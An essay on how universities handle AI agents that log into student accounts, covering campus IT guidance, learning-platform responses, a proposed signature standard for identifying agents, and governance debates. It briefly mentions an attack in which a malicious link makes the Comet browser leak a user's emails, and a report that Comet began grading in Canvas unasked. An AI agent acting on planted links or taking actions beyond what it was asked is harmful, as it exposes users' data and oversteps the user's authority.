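Universities wrote most of their AI rules for chatbots, which produce text and leave the user to decide what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, usually through the user's accounts. A rule about using AI to help write essays may not cover an agent that logs in and submits the essay.

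By December 2026 a student could get an agent for $20 a month. OpenAI's Dots had come only with a $100 plan when they launched in September. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also access a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

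Instructors already knew that earlier agents could do coursework. Students use the learning platform Canvas to find readings, take quizzes and submit assignments. When an instructor gave the AI browser Comet access to a test Canvas account, it "jumped right into completing quizzes", Mills wrote in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*.

### What universities decided

Universities mostly responded to AI agents with guidance, as they had to generative AI in 2023. IT and security staff seem to have played a larger part this time, probably because an agent with a university login is a security problem even if no one uses it for an assignment.

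The University of Missouri System tells people not to open Canvas in an unapproved AI browser, and to consult the IT division before using an agent with a university account. One reason is that an agent in a student's account could read the class list. The university's *AI Agents* also mentions a report that the Comet browser logged into Canvas and started grading without being asked.

Other universities set different limits on agents. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory from June 2026, recommends Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which the university licenses, and asks for IT review of custom agents. It keeps agents out of critical systems, such as clinical, HR, finance and research systems. Chapman University described an attack in which one malicious link could make the Comet browser leak a user's emails, but only urged people to consult IT before adopting such browsers (Chapman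 University's *Balancing productivity with security and privacy risks*, 2025).

These are approved-tool lists extended to agents. They suit employees doing university work with university software better than they suit students. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, treats an agent's actions as the user's own, so a user is responsible if their agent deletes a shared folder. It also tells users not to let an agent do anything they couldn't do themselves. That rule wouldn't stop an agent from taking a quiz for a student, because the student is allowed to take it. Vermont wrote the guidance mainly to protect data and systems, and presumably leaves quizzes to instructors.

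Efforts to block agents have been limited. The Missouri guidance warns that campus IT departments may stop people from installing agents on university-owned machines. An installation block would not stop one of OpenAI's Dots agents, because each gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). California's community colleges were testing network-level restrictions in late 2025.

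Most of the advice on teaching was to change assessments. Missouri suggests paper quizzes for courses that meet in person, and short recordings in which online students explain their work. It also suggests that instructors who allow AI for some purposes consider banning agents explicitly. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI*, on the provost's website, goes further than most in admitting that instructors can't deal with agents alone. It says the university can't detect agents in its learning platform and calls for it to take coordinated action.

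Harvard Extension School teaches most of its courses online, where agents make course-level rules hardest to enforce. In November 2026 it was nevertheless still encouraging instructors to write rules that "differ from and supersede" the school's own. Their policies ranged from outright bans to structured use, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026).

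A few universities made larger changes because of AI in general. After a cheating scandal, Princeton ended a tradition of unsupervised exams that was more than a century old. The University of Chicago's law school banned laptops, tablets and phones from first-year classes. Both cases come from an August 2026 New York Times report, which Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

An MIT committee concluded that AI could complete almost all of undergraduates' written assignments. It wanted faculty to be able to change the curriculum without "multi-committee, year-long review processes" (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). Those reviews are slow, but they also let faculty outside a department object. A faster process could still leave faculty in charge if an elected body ran it.

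### What the platform companies could do

Universities did not choose when some of these tools arrived. Staff at the University of Missouri System learned of Homework Help, an AI tool in Google's Chrome browser, on 2 September 2025. They alerted teaching centres the next day and then contacted Canvas and other suppliers (University of Missouri System, *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help*). Vendors had already added AI to software that universities license, but Chrome is a free browser on students' own laptops, so the university had no contract to renegotiate.

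Faculty and administrators raised their concerns about AI agents with the learning platforms. On 31 October 2025 the Academic Senate of Foothill College, a Californian community college, asked its district's chief technology officer to file a feature request with Instructure, the company behind Canvas. The senate's *Urgent Feature Request to Prevent Agentic AI Systems from Accessing Canvas* (2025) asks that Canvas detect and block agents. The California Virtual Campus, which supports online teaching at the state's community colleges, also raised the matter with Instructure's executives (California Virtual Campus, *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI*, 2025). Neither document mentions a contract term that would oblige the company to act.

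AI agents can get into Canvas in two ways, Renee Carney of Instructure's community team told a user who wanted the company to block them (*Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*). They can use an access token, a long code that lets a program use a student's account without opening the website. Universities can already stop students from creating tokens, and the California Virtual Campus recommends doing so. Agents can also click through the ordinary site after the student has logged in. To address this, Carney suggested lockdown browsers, which restrict what a computer can do during an exam, and assignments that AI does less well.

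Blackboard, a competing platform, said in *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* (autumn 2025) that no learning platform can reliably detect an agent, because it uses the student's account and so looks like the student. The company concluded that universities would have to respond through their own policies in the short term.

By February 2026 Blackboard was asking the companies that make agents to identify them. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) proposes a technical standard called HTTP Message Signatures. It would work roughly like this:

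1. The agent's maker attaches a cryptographic signature to every request that the agent sends to a website.
2. The learning platform checks the signature, which other software can't easily forge.
3. The platform records that an agent took the quiz or opened the page.
4. The university decides what to do about it.

Under the proposal, only agents whose makers cooperate would carry a signature, so a missing signature wouldn't show that a person did the work. A student who wanted to cheat could choose an agent that doesn't sign. The proposal would be more useful for students who want to use an agent openly, because a university could then permit some agents for some tasks.

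By August 2026 AI companies had not met educators' requests for agents to identify themselves on learning platforms, according to Sina's summary. Perplexity, which makes Comet, told the Times that identification would put students' privacy and safety at risk. This objection isn't very convincing in general, because the platform already knows which student has logged in. It is stronger in the case of a student who uses an agent because of a disability and would rather not tell every instructor.

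Amazon took Perplexity to court over much the same issue. In a complaint quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon demands that agents acting in customers' accounts identify themselves. Amazon runs its own shop, but most universities rent their learning platform and would have to persuade the supplier to cooperate.

The platform companies also have their own products to sell. In March 2026 Instructure launched an agent inside Canvas, which it presented as a way to take over time-consuming tasks (TechIntelPro's *Instructure Launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas LMS*, 2026). A company that sells its own agent may reasonably want to keep other agents out, or at least identify them, but it has little reason to tell universities to avoid agents altogether.

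Universities may have more influence over OpenAI than over Perplexity. Dutch institutions got Microsoft to reduce Copilot's privacy risks partly because they could refuse to switch it on. People can subscribe to a Dot without a university's permission, but OpenAI also wants universities to renew their ChatGPT contracts. California State, for example, could make signed identification a condition of keeping its contract.

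### One student's agent

Suppose a student is taking an online sociology course at an American university. She pays for a Dot, gives it her Canvas login and asks it to keep her on track. The syllabus lets students use AI for brainstorming and editing if they disclose it, and does not mention agents. (The case is invented, but the University of Missouri System describes a demonstration in which an earlier OpenAI agent logged into Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.)

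Under the usual split, the instructor decides about coursework, and central offices decide about tools and data:

| What the agent does | Who would normally decide | Where the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in as the student | The IT office | It can forbid this but probably can't see it |
| Copies deadlines into her calendar | The IT office | Nobody is well placed to permit it |
| Reads the class list and other students' posts | The IT and privacy offices | The other students don't know |
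| Posts in a class discussion | The instructor | The syllabus covers help with writing, not taking part |
| Takes a quiz | The instructor, then the conduct office | The rule is fairly clear, but evidence is scarce |
| Emails the instructor to ask for an extension | Perhaps nobody | It isn't coursework, and she may use a private email account |

The quiz is the easiest case to judge, because most integrity codes already forbid unauthorised assistance and having software take the whole quiz goes well beyond brainstorming. It would be hard to prove, though, because the platform's records would show only that her account took the quiz. An unusually fast time might make the instructor suspicious, but an agent can also work slowly.

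The calendar case is harder to decide, even though almost nobody would object to what the agent does. The instructor could agree to it but can't approve a tool for the university's systems. At Missouri, instructors who want students to use agents are supposed to ask them to keep the agents out of Canvas. The IT office could approve the Dot, but it would have to vouch for a consumer product that the university doesn't license. Refusing is easier, but it would also deny the agent's help to a student with a disability who has trouble keeping track of deadlines.

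It is also unclear whether she has broken an IT rule. The Missouri page offers guidelines and is written mainly for instructors. A student elsewhere might find a similar page only if she looked for it, and might reasonably take it as advice.

The discussion post affects people who had no part in her decision, such as another student who may spend half an hour replying to a Dot. The California Virtual Campus recommends that academic honesty policies, both institution-wide and in syllabuses, explicitly cover agents and "digital impersonation". Such a rule would cover the discussion post, and could cover the email if its wording extended beyond assignments. A senate could adopt it and still let instructors decide how students use AI in an essay.

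Another reason to want a common rule is that a student's agent has one login for all her courses. Chatbot rules can differ between courses because the student decides each time whether to open the chatbot. But if sociology permits agents, economics allows them only for reading and English bans them, she has to make her agent follow three sets of rules while she isn't watching it.

Under the usual division of responsibilities, no university office decides whether an AI agent identifies itself. The university has authority over the student but can't see the agent. OpenAI could have its agent identify itself to the instructor, but it has no general duty to do so. Unless a contract or law creates that duty, the decision stays with the company, which is paid by the student.

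### Shared governance and company rules

Dotan, Parker and Radzilowicz (2024) argue in *Responsible Adoption of Generative AI in Higher Education* that universities should not govern AI as companies commonly do, with managers setting rules that employees must follow. Their argument grew out of a University of Pittsburgh committee that the provost and the head of research requested. Its 29 members, mostly faculty, met about every two weeks in autumn 2023.

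Dotan and colleagues object to top-down rules because such rules conflict with academic freedom and the faculty's role in governing a university, and because research benefits when people try different approaches. They prefer "points to consider", a list of matters, such as academic freedom, scientific standards, the risk of harm and fair access, that people should weigh before deciding for themselves. They also suggest putting dates on rules so that someone reviews them as the technology changes.

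However, the Pittsburgh committee accepted that central rules were appropriate for academic integrity, buying AI tools, and sensitive processes such as hiring and admissions. A university can negotiate a better price than a single department can, and is more likely to get a vendor to reveal how it handles data.

The sociology student's agent raises questions of integrity and of data protection at once. So even on an account that favours faculty discretion, agents call for more central rules than chatbots did. The committee also wanted people to consider how immediate, how large and how reversible the effects of using AI would be. A student can delete a bad paragraph from a chatbot before anyone reads it, but can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. (Applying the test to agents is an extension, since the committee was discussing generative AI in 2023.)

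Discretion also works only if instructors use it. In the informal survey that accompanied the committee's work, faculty reported having an AI policy in about half of their courses. The share was 75% in English and 38% in the other seven departments surveyed. By 2026 many more instructors had rules, but rules written before agents may leave a similar gap in guidance on using them.

Dotan and colleagues did not study any companies, so their contrast relies on other people's descriptions of company practice. The contrast may also be overstated. They note that drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry have used "points to consider" too, so organisations without a faculty senate can also leave room for individual judgement.

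### How far universities stand for other organisations

Three patterns in the university record could plausibly recur when companies, hospitals and government agencies adopt agents. The table's first column describes what happened at universities, and the second is extrapolation.

| Observed at universities | What might happen elsewhere | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Several offices made separate decisions about AI, sometimes without knowing of each other | Other large organisations will divide decisions about agents in a similar way | A chief executive can more easily put one person in charge |
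| AI arrived in software updates that nobody had ordered | Agents will arrive in the same way | Organisations that control their staff's computers can block more of them |
| Faculty often heard about a contract after the university had signed it | Employees will also hear late | There are few public records to check |

The prediction about software updates is the safest, because it depends mostly on suppliers, who sell the same products to many kinds of organisation. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots already work with Slack and Microsoft Teams, so a consumer agent can reach an office as well as a classroom. But employers can usually stop it more easily. Blackboard noted that real prevention requires control of the network or the device, which universities seldom have over students. Many companies issue their employees' laptops and can dismiss anyone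 who ignores the rules.

Companies can also push adoption harder than universities can. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly ordered their staff to use AI, and few provosts could give faculty the same order. A professor with tenure, which protects against dismissal without serious cause, can refuse to use an agent and say so at a senate meeting. Most company employees have neither that protection nor a similar forum. The main conflict in a company may therefore be over compulsory use, while universities have argued more about what students may do and who approved the contract.

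The hospital human resource managers mentioned earlier were as cautious about timing as Eindhoven, but their interviews were about skills rather than agents and do not show whether nurses or doctors had a say. Doctors have professional authority over treatment, somewhat as faculty have over teaching, so a hospital could face the same kind of argument over whether an AI licence is infrastructure or part of the professional work.

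Government agencies also resemble public universities in that open-records laws often cover them, but agencies rarely have anything like a faculty senate. If an agency consulted its employees late, a reporter might still find out, but the employees would probably have to object through a union or their managers.

Late consultation is the hardest pattern to extend to private companies. The late notice at Colorado is known publicly because a faculty member complained at a meeting and the Boulder assembly published the minutes. Equally late notice at a company might be recorded only in an internal email. Universities may therefore look worse at consulting people only because more of their decision-making is public, and comparing them with companies would require internal records that seldom become public outside a lawsuit.
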